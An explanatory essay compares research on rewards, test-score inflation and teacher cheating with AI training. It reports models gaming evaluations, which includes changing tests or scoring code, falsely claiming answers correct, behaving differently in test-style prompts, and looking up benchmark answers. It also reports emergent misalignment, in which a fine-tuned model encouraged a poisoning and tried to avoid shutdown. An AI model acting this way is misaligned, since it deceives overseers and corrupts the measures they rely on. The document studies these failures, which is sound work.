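By the early 1990s the finding had become a general warning against rewards, which one psychology textbook summarized as "A reward a day makes work out of play." Judy Cameron and David Pierce of the University of Alberta then combined about 100 experiments in a 1994 meta-analysis. They found that praise increased interest and that rewards did harm only when people were promised a tangible reward regardless of how well they did. Even then, people liked the task as much as unrewarded people did and spent only slightly less free time on it.

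Three sets of critics replied, among them Lepper and colleagues, who said it was meaningless to ask about the overall effect of rewards. In *The Debate about Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1996) answered that claims about this overall effect were leading teachers to avoid all rewards. They also argued that the factors their critics wanted to add would narrow the harmful effect further, since most studies of those factors started from the one harmful arrangement.

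In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan published a larger meta-analysis, of 128 experiments, with much more negative results. Rewards for taking part had an effect of −0.40 on the free time people spent on the activity, compared with −0.36 for finishing and −0.28 for doing well. An effect of −0.40 means that only about 34% of rewarded people would spend more time on the activity than the average unrewarded person. Positive feedback had an effect of +0.33.

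The two camps agree more than their tone suggests. Both found that praise helps and that promising a prize merely for taking part does harm. They disagree mainly about prizes for doing well, where the result depends on how the analyst classifies the experiments. An earlier meta-analysis, by Tang and Hall, found harm from such prizes in seven studies, but Cameron and Pierce say that six of the seven rewarded people for doing the task, however well they did it.

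A later meta-analysis by Cameron's group separated dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased interest in dull tasks. On interesting tasks, tangible rewards promised in advance did harm if they were only loosely tied to performance. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied that the new analysis seemed to repeat the errors of the earlier ones.

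Later research has mostly shifted to how interest and incentives together predict performance. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) combined results for more than 212,000 people at school, at work and in sport. People who were more interested in the activity itself performed better whether or not there were incentives, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.45. Interest was the better predictor of the quality of work, and incentives were the better predictor of its quantity. Interest was a weaker predictor of performance when incentives depended directly on performance. Because these are correlations, they don't show whether the incentives had lowered anyone's interest, but they do show that interest and incentives can coexist.

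There is less evidence from real classrooms. Fryer gave pupils in his payment trials a questionnaire about their interest in schoolwork and found little sign that the money had reduced it. In *Effects of reward strategies in gamified learning on academic performance*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found only two studies that compared game-like lessons with and without tangible rewards, and they still describe the dispute as open. Bardach (2024) suggests that incentives may hinder learners once they have started to gain knowledge and want more of it.

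In the analysis by Wisniewski and colleagues, feedback had an average effect of 0.33 on motivation, compared with 0.51 on cognitive outcomes such as achievement. About 21% of the 109 effects on motivation were negative, and 86% of those (roughly 20 of 23) came from uninformative rewards or punishments. Wisniewski and colleagues don't report how many of the positive effects came from rewards, so the 86% doesn't show how likely a reward is to lower motivation. It does suggest that feedback that lowers motivation usually tells people little about how to do the activity.

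### Why a promise might do harm

Deci and Ryan's explanation, cognitive evaluation theory, is that people want to feel both competent and in charge of what they do. A reward raises their interest when it conveys that they did well and lowers it when it conveys that they acted because someone made them. This would explain why praise usually helps and why a prize for simply taking part is so harmful, since the prize carries no information about competence.

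Lepper and colleagues had a different explanation, based on the idea that people infer their own motives partly from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. A girl who draws without expecting a prize can conclude that she likes drawing. If an adult has promised her a certificate for drawing, the certificate is enough to explain why she draws, and she may give less weight to her own liking for it. Psychologists call this overjustification, because the child has more reasons than she needs.

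Both accounts fit the result for the surprise certificate, which can't have controlled the drawing or explained it. Cameron and Pierce describe an experiment in which making the reward more noticeable increased the harm, as either account would predict. Another experiment separates the accounts a little, because an unattractive reward reduced interest and an attractive one did not. This result fits overjustification poorly, since a prize the child wants should be a better explanation for her drawing than one she doesn't care about. A single experiment can't settle the question, though.

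### Taking the reward away from a model

An undermining experiment needs an activity the learner already does unprompted, a reward, and a period after the reward stops. A developer could easily arrange all three for a language model. Suppose the model checks its arithmetic in 25% of its answers, and rewards raise this to 90%. When training stops, the model still checks its arithmetic in 90% of its answers. The rate doesn't fall even if training continues with a reward of 0 for every attempt, because equal rewards produce no update. To lower the rate, the developer would have to reward something else.

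The training update depends on the size of the reward, so promising the reward beforehand makes no difference unless developers write the promise into the prompt. The model can then learn to behave differently when that text is present.

### Curiosity as a bonus

Researchers in reinforcement learning also use the term "intrinsic motivation", but they mean something else by it. Some tasks give so few rewards that a program acting at random almost never finds one. Developers can add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

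r = r_task + β / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the program has been in situation s, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1 point and the hundredth earns 0.1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) applied this bonus, using estimated counts, to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must get past many dangers before scoring. The program reached 15 rooms with the bonus and only 2 without it.

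Another version rewards surprise, measured by how badly the program predicted what it would see next. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television with unpredictable pictures in a simulated maze. The program could get rewards by staying in front of the television, which slowed its search for the exit.

In both versions, the bonus is a number that the developers add to the reward, so a promised prize doesn't reduce it. A novelty bonus is also designed to fade with practice, which a child's love of drawing doesn't have to do.

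A novelty bonus can still produce something that looks like undermining. Suppose one program gets task rewards at a certain spot and goes there 400 times, while another gets none and goes there 25 times. When the task rewards stop, the novelty bonus at that spot is 0.05 for the first program and 0.2 for the second, so the first has a weaker incentive to return because the spot is more familiar. Familiarity can't explain the nursery school result, because the children who got a surprise certificate had drawn for just as long as the others and kept their interest.

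### Narrow training and wider conduct

Lepper and colleagues changed the apparent reason for an activity and found that this affected what children did later, in a different setting. In the closest parallel from AI training, experiments on language models have found that the apparent reason for a trained behavior can also affect what a model does in other situations.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure computer code without telling them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, and about 20% of its answers to a set of open questions were misaligned (harmful or hostile to people). Models trained on the same code, but with requests changed so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such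 as a security class, did not misbehave in this way in the original tests.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on much milder behavior. Their data had over a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting the way its work would be graded, on small tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. None of the examples was harmful in itself. The trained models then exploited other grading schemes and preferred less knowledgeable graders. One of them, GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to avoid being shut down.

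These models learned by imitating written examples, not from rewards for their own attempts. The two methods are related, since imitation uses the policy gradient formula with every advantage set to 1 and someone else's answers in place of the model's own. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) provides direct evidence from reinforcement learning. In that study, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks in training became misaligned more broadly.

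### Asking for the bad behavior

If the request can stop the spread, developers can add one on purpose. Two papers from 2025 call this method *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, developers include an instruction in the prompt that asks for or allows the unwanted behavior. They remove the instruction when the model goes into use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still in capitals, because the instruction had accounted only for the Spanish. The same method greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues got similar results with models that learned to write code only to pass particular tests. They also found that an instruction works better the more strongly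 it brings out the unwanted behavior before training.

This may be because the model has less to learn from an answer that the prompt has already made likely, so training on that answer changes its general habits less. In the toy policy with one adjustable number, imitating an answer that has probability p pushes that number up by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the model would give the bad answer only 1% of the time, 1 − p is 0.99. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 90%, 1 − p is 0.1, so the push is about a tenth as large.

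MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using this method to train its Claude models.

### Bad conduct that returns with a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bad conduct had really gone by asking models the usual open questions, with and without some feature of the training data added to the prompt. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

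| Training | Ordinary prompt | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | below 0.4% | Answer in a code template | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near 0% | Answer in a code template | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | near 0% | Mention of materials for a class | 7.1% |
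| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" | 8.7% |

The last row covers a single question, which drew no misaligned answers when it mentioned a road trip instead. The third row revises the 2025 finding that a legitimate request prevents the spread of misalignment. In GPT-4.1, the request had partly hidden the misalignment, although GPT-4o, trained on the same data, gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the cue.

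Inoculation had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Afterwards, the model could give misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The original model and one trained on secure code did not.

Another experiment trained a model on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the same unusual format as the 90. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in nine of ten copies of the model. But when the prompt included that instruction again, the rate in those nine was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters"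 often made the model call itself Hitler again. Results varied a lot between copies, and with a differently worded inoculation, the name returned only when the prompt included an instruction very similar to that inoculation.

Training that was closer to real reinforcement learning produced fewer misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they repeated this instruction after training, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself, as it would in reinforcement learning. With self-written examples, harmless or opposite instructions produced no misaligned answers. However, their study did not use reinforcement learning, and MacDiarmid and colleagues measured their 75 to 90% drop in misconduct without the inoculation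 instruction in the test prompts. It is therefore unknown how much misconduct would return if the instruction were repeated to a model trained at full scale.

### Reasons and cues

The parallel with the nursery school partly holds. In both cases, learners given an outside reason for a behavior later show less of it, once the reason is absent, than learners who did the same thing without one. Children who drew for a certificate drew less in free play, and models that wrote bad code on request misbehaved less in ordinary conversation. Overjustification also predicts that the behavior will return when the reason does, as the inoculated models' misconduct did.

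The comparison between the child and the model fails when the instruction is reversed. A girl who has decided that she draws for certificates has no reason to start drawing when she hears that there will be none. But the model often showed the trained behavior when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", because that sentence shares most of its words with the training instruction. The model had learned to connect the behavior with features of the text, whether or not those features gave a reason for it. The toy calculation similarly needs only the probability of an answer and involves no judgment about why anyone gave it.

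Two findings come closer to self-attribution. Dubiński and colleagues cite research in which models rated themselves as more harmful after training on bad examples, and as less harmful after the training was reversed. This shows that a model's description of itself can follow its conduct, but not that the description causes the conduct. Dubiński and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers that came with written reasoning, such as that the user wants an incorrect answer. Under the original instruction, 3.1% of its later answers were misaligned, compared with 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and 18.4% in an earlier run with answers written without reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on including the stated reason.

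A weight update has no counterpart to loss of autonomy, because it contains no message that could feel controlling. The undermining effect is therefore no argument against training models with rewards. Developers can take a narrower lesson from this research: the text around a rewarded behavior affects where else the behavior appears, and a model that passes tests with ordinary prompts may still fail when a prompt resembles its training data.

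## Gaming the grade

Even when a reward doesn't reduce a learner's interest, the learner may find a way to earn the reward without learning anything. Pupils do this with tutoring software, schools with state tests, and language models in training, where developers call it reward hacking.

### Guessing through a tutoring program

Tutoring programs offer hints and mark each answer immediately, and pupils can misuse both features. A pupil can click for hints until the program shows the answer, or type 1, 2, 3, 4 until it accepts one. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) calls this "gaming the system" and measures how it relates to learning.

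The study included 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 in five mathematics classes, who were learning to draw scatterplots, graphs that show how two quantities are related. An observer watched each pupil for 20 seconds, in an order fixed beforehand, while appearing to look at someone else. The observer recorded gaming only after seeing several rapid, systematic wrong answers or requests for help in that time. There were 563 observations, about eight per pupil.

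Pupils spent only 3% of their time gaming, compared with 11% chatting about other things. But gaming had a correlation of −0.38 with final test scores, while chatting had a correlation of −0.19, which was not statistically significant. If lost time were the whole problem, chatting should have lowered scores more. Gaming predicted the final score about as well as the pupil's score before the lesson did.

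Pupils who gamed the software also knew less to begin with. The eight who gamed most scored 8% on the first test and 44% on the last. Another 24 pupils who started just as low but never gamed went from 7% to 68%. The difference could be due to chance, since only eight pupils gamed often (p = 0.10). Something else may cause both gaming and poor results. Baker and colleagues suspect that pupils game because they feel helpless or care more about finishing than learning, rather than because the subject bores them. *Modeling and Understanding Students' Off-Task Behavior* mentions further studies that link gaming to poorer learning.

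### Test scores and what pupils know

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell described a similar problem in whole institutions. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to measure.

In American schools, that number is often a test score. During the 1990s, many states began to reward and punish schools for their results on the state test. To check whether rising scores reflect real learning, researchers compare them with scores on a test that has no consequences for the school, often the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test given to samples of pupils. If scores rise much more on the state test, the likely reason is score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in learning.

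Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, made this comparison for Texas, whose results had become known as the "Texas miracle." Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color. In three comparisons of NAEP gains across subjects and grades, Texas improved more than the country only in fourth-grade mathematics.

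The two tests also showed different gaps between white and Black students. On NAEP, white fourth-graders in Texas scored a standard deviation higher in reading than Black fourth-graders in 1998, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk considerably.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between school averages. But the correlation between schools' averages on the state mathematics test and on the other mathematics test was only 0.02, so ranking these schools by state scores would not have helped predict their ranking on the other test. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, so the rest of Texas may have been different.

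Kentucky tried to avoid the problem by using tasks that asked pupils to demonstrate their skills, instead of relying on multiple-choice questions. Education Week (1994) reported that the share of fourth-graders proficient in reading had risen from 7% to 12%. The state's education commissioner called the results "a clear indication" that its reforms were working. But in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed the early gains in their schools far more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

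In *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron (1999) examined whether Kentucky's score gains were real. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, lists their study among several in which results on high-stakes and low-stakes tests of the same subject diverged. Scores on the low-stakes test in this research often rise much more slowly or not at all. Neal adds that this does not definitively prove that scores were inflated, because no two tests cover exactly the same material.

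Daniel Koretz explained in Education Week (2008) that a test covers only a small sample of a subject, as an opinion poll covers a small sample of voters. This does little harm when nothing depends on the result, but high stakes give teachers a reason to concentrate on the sampled material and neglect the rest.

Suppose a subject has 100 topics and the test covers 20 of them. A class that knows half of every topic scores 50%. If the teacher moves lesson time to the 20 tested topics, pupils might come to know 80% of those and 45% of the others. Even if every question on the test is good, the score then rises by 30 points while knowledge of the whole subject rises by only 2, from 50% to 52% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 45%).

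*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes this and attributes score inflation to lax test security, whatever the stakes. The Texas results cannot separate the two explanations, because teachers there gave the test to their own pupils, and the state published the questions afterwards and used very similar ones the next year. But security alone can't fix the problem in the example, because a teacher who knows only which topics are on the test can still neglect the others.

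### Detecting cheating in Chicago

Some teachers went further and changed their pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for signs of this in the answers of Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 8 between 1993 and 2000. They combined two kinds of evidence because they didn't have the answer sheets and so could not check for erasures.

One was a jump in scores that didn't last. If a teacher fakes a gain, the pupils should do unusually badly the next year, when a different teacher has them. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest) and calculated

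S = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils next year)²

A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.10 scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.60, for a score of 1.06.

The other evidence was a strange pattern of answers. For example, half of a weak class might give the same correct answers to the last five questions, which are usually the hardest. Pupils might also get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

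Either sign can have an innocent explanation, but in honest classrooms the two are almost unrelated. If 5% of classes show each sign and the signs are independent, only 0.25% should show both. A much larger share suggests cheating. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. When they altered answers to simulate cheating, their method missed many moderate cases, so the true figure is probably higher.

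Cheating also responded to incentives. After Chicago raised the stakes of its tests in 1996, particularly for low-achieving pupils, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes and did not increase in others.

In 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt check their method by choosing classes for a closely monitored retest. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003), the 117 classes included some that the method had flagged, some with large gains but normal answer patterns, and some chosen at random. Scores in the flagged classes fell by more than one grade equivalent, roughly what a typical pupil gains in a year. In reading, the classes with large gains but normal answer patterns improved slightly. This is strong evidence that the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching.

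### Models that cheat on tests

In late 2025 NIST, the US government's standards institute, described several cases of AI models exploiting the tests that were supposed to measure their abilities:

- METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, saw them change tests or scoring code and find existing answers to the tasks.
- Scale AI, a company that also tests models, caught them looking up benchmark answers on the web. When it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.
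- In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software, some models searched the project's history for information from later versions of the code.
- Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

NIST counts a solution as cheating for this purpose if the evaluator didn't intend it, even if the model broke no stated rule. This definition doesn't settle whether the model should have known better. Either way, the score no longer measures the intended ability, and a model that sticks to the intent of the task looks worse than one that doesn't.

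Researchers have also produced this behavior on purpose. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which researchers trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning on four tasks with built-in loopholes:

- Harmful requests came in different writing styles. Models learned to refuse them in the style of a test and comply with them in the style of ordinary use.
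- Models had to grade their own answers. When checks were rare, they learned to claim that every answer was correct.
- The reward for a summary depended on how many word sequences it shared with a reference text. Models learned to increase the overlap at the expense of a useful summary.
- Models had to submit code in a file that also contained a field for the score. They learned to change the score.

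Nobody told the models to cheat, but some did by chance, earned a reward, and then cheated more often. Exploits learned on one task also carried over to others, and models trained on a cheating model's output cheated more. More seriously, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that cheating on programming tasks can spread to wider misconduct.

The researchers had planted these loopholes, so the experiments show that models can learn to exploit them, but not how common such loopholes are in commercial training.

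### Why a good measure stops working

Pupils, schools and models can all game a grade because a grade that normally tracks the goal becomes a less reliable measure of it when they try hard to raise the grade. Pupils who get answers right in a tutoring program have usually understood something, unless they are typing every possible answer. Likewise, code that passes its tests usually works, unless a model has rewritten the tests.

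This is popularly called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the law's central ideas to Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975. The paper discusses several ways the law can operate, two of which matter most for its results.

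One is random error in the measure. Suppose each score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, with both averaging zero and following bell curves. The expected true quality of an answer with score s is then

E[X | score = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Choosing the highest-scoring answer partly means choosing the luckiest one. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. But an answer that scores 3 still has a higher expected quality, 1.5, so this kind of error exaggerates progress without reversing it.

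True quality can fall when optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the examples people compared, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. This works well until training makes answers far longer than any example. Gao and colleagues saw trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

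### A formula for too much optimization

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far training can push a reward model's score before true quality falls. Having people judge so many answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then selected answers that a small model scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and used the large model's scores to measure "true" quality.

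They measured the amount of optimization by how far the new policy π had moved from the original policy π₀:

KL = E[ log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) ]  and  d = √KL

The average is over answers y from the new policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the policies are identical and grows as the new one more often gives answers that the old one rarely gave.

The simplest kind of optimization is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. This changes no weights, but the selected answers have a different distribution, with KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that true quality followed the formula

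R(d) = d (α − βd)

where R is the improvement over the original policy. The constant α describes the early benefit of optimization, and β describes how quickly the reward model misleads. Both depend on the reward model.

As an example, take α = 1 and β = 0.25. These are invented values, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Improvement in true quality R |
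|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The answer selected from 60,000 has a higher reward than the one selected from 10, but it is worse. With about 24 million answers, the improvement would disappear entirely.

For reinforcement learning, they found a similar formula, with a logarithm that slows the decline:

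R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results of a later experiment with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the original, but in these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

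The experiments used GPT-3-generation models, which were too weak to manipulate their own grading. Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. Some models in NIST's examples did manipulate their grading, by changing their scoring code, and a smooth curve is unlikely to predict when a model will find such a shortcut.

### Later work on the formula

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, still rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. This suggests that the problem comes from the limited information in the comparisons and can arise without a separate reward model.

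Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they proved that the improvement can't exceed

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the cap on KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving farther from the original policy can't raise the limit, and only more comparisons can.

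More comparisons don't raise the limit much, though. If p is 1%, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum improvement from 2.9 standard deviations to 4.2, an increase of less than 50%.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M itself fit almost as well, but the square root fit better for the larger ones. Aouad and colleagues also used a large model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a policy. The result may differ in full reinforcement learning with human judges.

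### Comparing the remedies

Schools and developers have tried similar remedies, with different amounts of evidence for each.

| Remedy | Evidence in schools | Evidence for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Audit tests and held-out evaluations | Revealed gains on state tests that other tests did not match | Revealed training gains that did not extend to new problems |
| Less predictable questions | Good arguments, little direct evidence | Blocking access to published answers lowered scores |
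| Several measures | Experts recommend them, with little direct evidence | Groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it |
| Penalties for detected cheating | Cheating was less common where it was harder or paid less | Rare checks failed to prevent false claims |

An audit test is a second test that nobody has a reason to game, such as NAEP in Texas. The equivalent for models is a held-out evaluation, which developers keep out of training. Adhinarta and colleagues tested SDPO this way, on programming problems the model had not seen. Anthropic found that training on near-copies of an evaluation improved the model's score on that evaluation but not its conduct in held-out tests. Audits have the best evidence of the four remedies, but they detect score inflation without preventing it.

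An audit also loses its value if people use it as a target. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model, tests them all on a held-out evaluation with a standard error of 2 points, and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that version will appear 3.7 points better than it is, even though nobody trained on the evaluation. For an unbiased estimate, the developer needs another test that played no part in the choice.

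Less predictable questions should help because they leave less to memorize. But Neal points out that test makers have good reasons to keep tests predictable. To compare one year's pupils with the next, they need to reuse some questions or try some out beforehand, and in many testing systems at least 20% of the questions come from the previous year. Test makers also want these questions to represent the whole test, which makes them ideal for drilling.

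Neal therefore proposes two separate systems. A predictable, low-stakes test would measure what pupils know, and an unpredictable test would judge educators. The second test would only need to rank pupils reliably, not compare one year with another. Klein and colleagues suggest drawing questions from banks of thousands. In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, Koretz (2005) also recommends redesigning tests and using several measures, but says these alternatives need experiments and rigorous evaluation.

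Developers can update the reward model by collecting fresh human comparisons of the current model's answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training over the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add βd log k to true quality. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round gives its best result, 1.36, at d = 2.72, and four rounds over the same distance would give 3.24. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

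Using several measures works best when they make different mistakes. Averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the standard deviation of the error in half. If all four learned from similar data and overrate long answers, the average will overrate them too. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which groups of reward models reduced reward hacking, including one with the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate" in its title. A pupil's test score and her teacher's judgment probably share fewer errors than four reward models trained on the same comparisons.

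Penalties are harder to assess. In Chicago, cheating was less common in mixed-grade classes, where pupils took two different tests at once, and in classes with many pupils whose scores didn't count. This shows that the effort and reward of cheating mattered, but not how well punishment works. In tutoring software, a response to gaming halved its frequency, according to Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System*. *Modeling and Understanding Students' Off-Task Behavior* warns, though, that discouraging pupils from chatting may lead them to game the software instead.

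For a model that grades its own work, we can calculate how often a developer must check. Suppose a claim to be correct earns 1 if nobody checks it, a false claim costs c if someone does, and admitting a mistake earns 0. If a check happens with probability q, the expected reward for a false claim is

(1 − q) − qc

which is positive whenever q is below 1/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the developer must check more than half of all claims to make honesty pay. With a penalty of 9, more than a tenth is enough. The dishonest models in IBM's experiment fit this reasoning, since rare checks made false claims profitable.

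Penalties can also teach a model to cheat in ways the developer can't detect. Suppose four of eight attempts fail honestly and earn 0, two cheat crudely and earn −1, and two cheat subtly and earn +1 because the checker misses them. The average reward is 0, so the subtle cheats have an advantage of +1 and become more likely. The penalty suppresses only the cheating the checker detects. Jacob and Levitt similarly note that a sophisticated teacher could avoid a telltale block of identical answers by skipping some questions.

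### How gaming differs in training

The problem is worse for developers because models make so many more attempts than pupils do. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a loophole by luck. A class of 30 pupils who each take ten tests a year has about a 3% chance of finding it that year. In a training run with a million attempts, a model would find it about 100 times, and each success can make the next one more likely. Models that can read the test code may be able to find the loophole without relying on luck.

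A pupil also has a reason to want an accurate grade, because it shows what she still needs to learn. If she guesses her way through scatterplots, she will have trouble in the next lesson that uses them. Pupils don't always act on this reason, as those in Baker and colleagues' study show, and a teacher whose pay depends on scores has a reason to want high ones even if they are inaccurate. But a model in training doesn't use its reward to decide what to study, so an accurate low score has no advantage for it over an inaccurate high one.

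Developers can investigate cheating much more thoroughly than schools can. Jacob and Levitt had to infer it from patterns of answers, and Chicago could retest only a small number of classes. A developer can store every attempt, search for changes to the scoring code, and repair the checker. Unlike a school, it can also start again from a copy of the model saved before the cheating began.

That power is useful only if someone notices the problem. IBM Research reports that exploits often appeared alongside real improvements, so a rising score can hide them. People can't read millions of attempts. An automatic monitor is also an imperfect measure, and training may exploit it if its judgment affects the reward.

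Score inflation therefore has a close counterpart in AI training, because both result from pressure on an imperfect measure. But the Texas figures can't predict how much of a model's improvement is real. To find out, developers need a test they haven't used to train the model or to choose which version to release.

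## When the grader rewards what pleases

Most North American universities ask students to rate their professors near the end of a course, and many use the ratings in decisions about hiring, pay and promotion. This makes sense if students give higher ratings to professors who teach them more. A language model trained on people's judgments is in a similar position, because the people it is supposed to help also rate it.

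### Ratings and grades in later courses

It is hard to test whether ratings track learning. Good students may choose good professors, and a professor who sets an easy exam can make a class look successful. The US Air Force Academy avoids both problems because it assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of 10,534 students who attended the academy between 2000 and 2007. It concentrated on introductory calculus, where one professor marked the first exam question for every student, another marked the second, and so on, so a lenient marker couldn't favor his own class. All the students, including humanities majors, then had to take more advanced courses in mathematics, science and engineering.

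Carrell and West ranked the calculus professors by their ratings, by their students' results in calculus, and by the same students' results in the later courses.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and results in calculus | 0.36 |
| Ratings and results in later courses | −0.31 |
| Results in calculus and results in later courses | −0.68 |

The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh in calculus results. Students of senior professors tended to do worse in calculus but better in later courses. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it. Carrell and West call this explanation speculation.

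These differences are small in absolute terms. A professor one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised their later results by only 0.05 standard deviations. The −0.68 also looks stronger than the underlying estimates justify. To estimate how much of a professor's effect on calculus results lasted into later courses, Carrell and West divided the covariance of the two effects by the variance of the first:

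ρ = −0.0004 / 0.0028 ≈ −0.14

This is not significantly different from zero, so the safer conclusion is that the gains in calculus didn't last, rather than that they turned into losses. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers more subjects, Carrell and West describe ratings only as "poor predictors" of later achievement.

### Why a student might rate a better teacher lower

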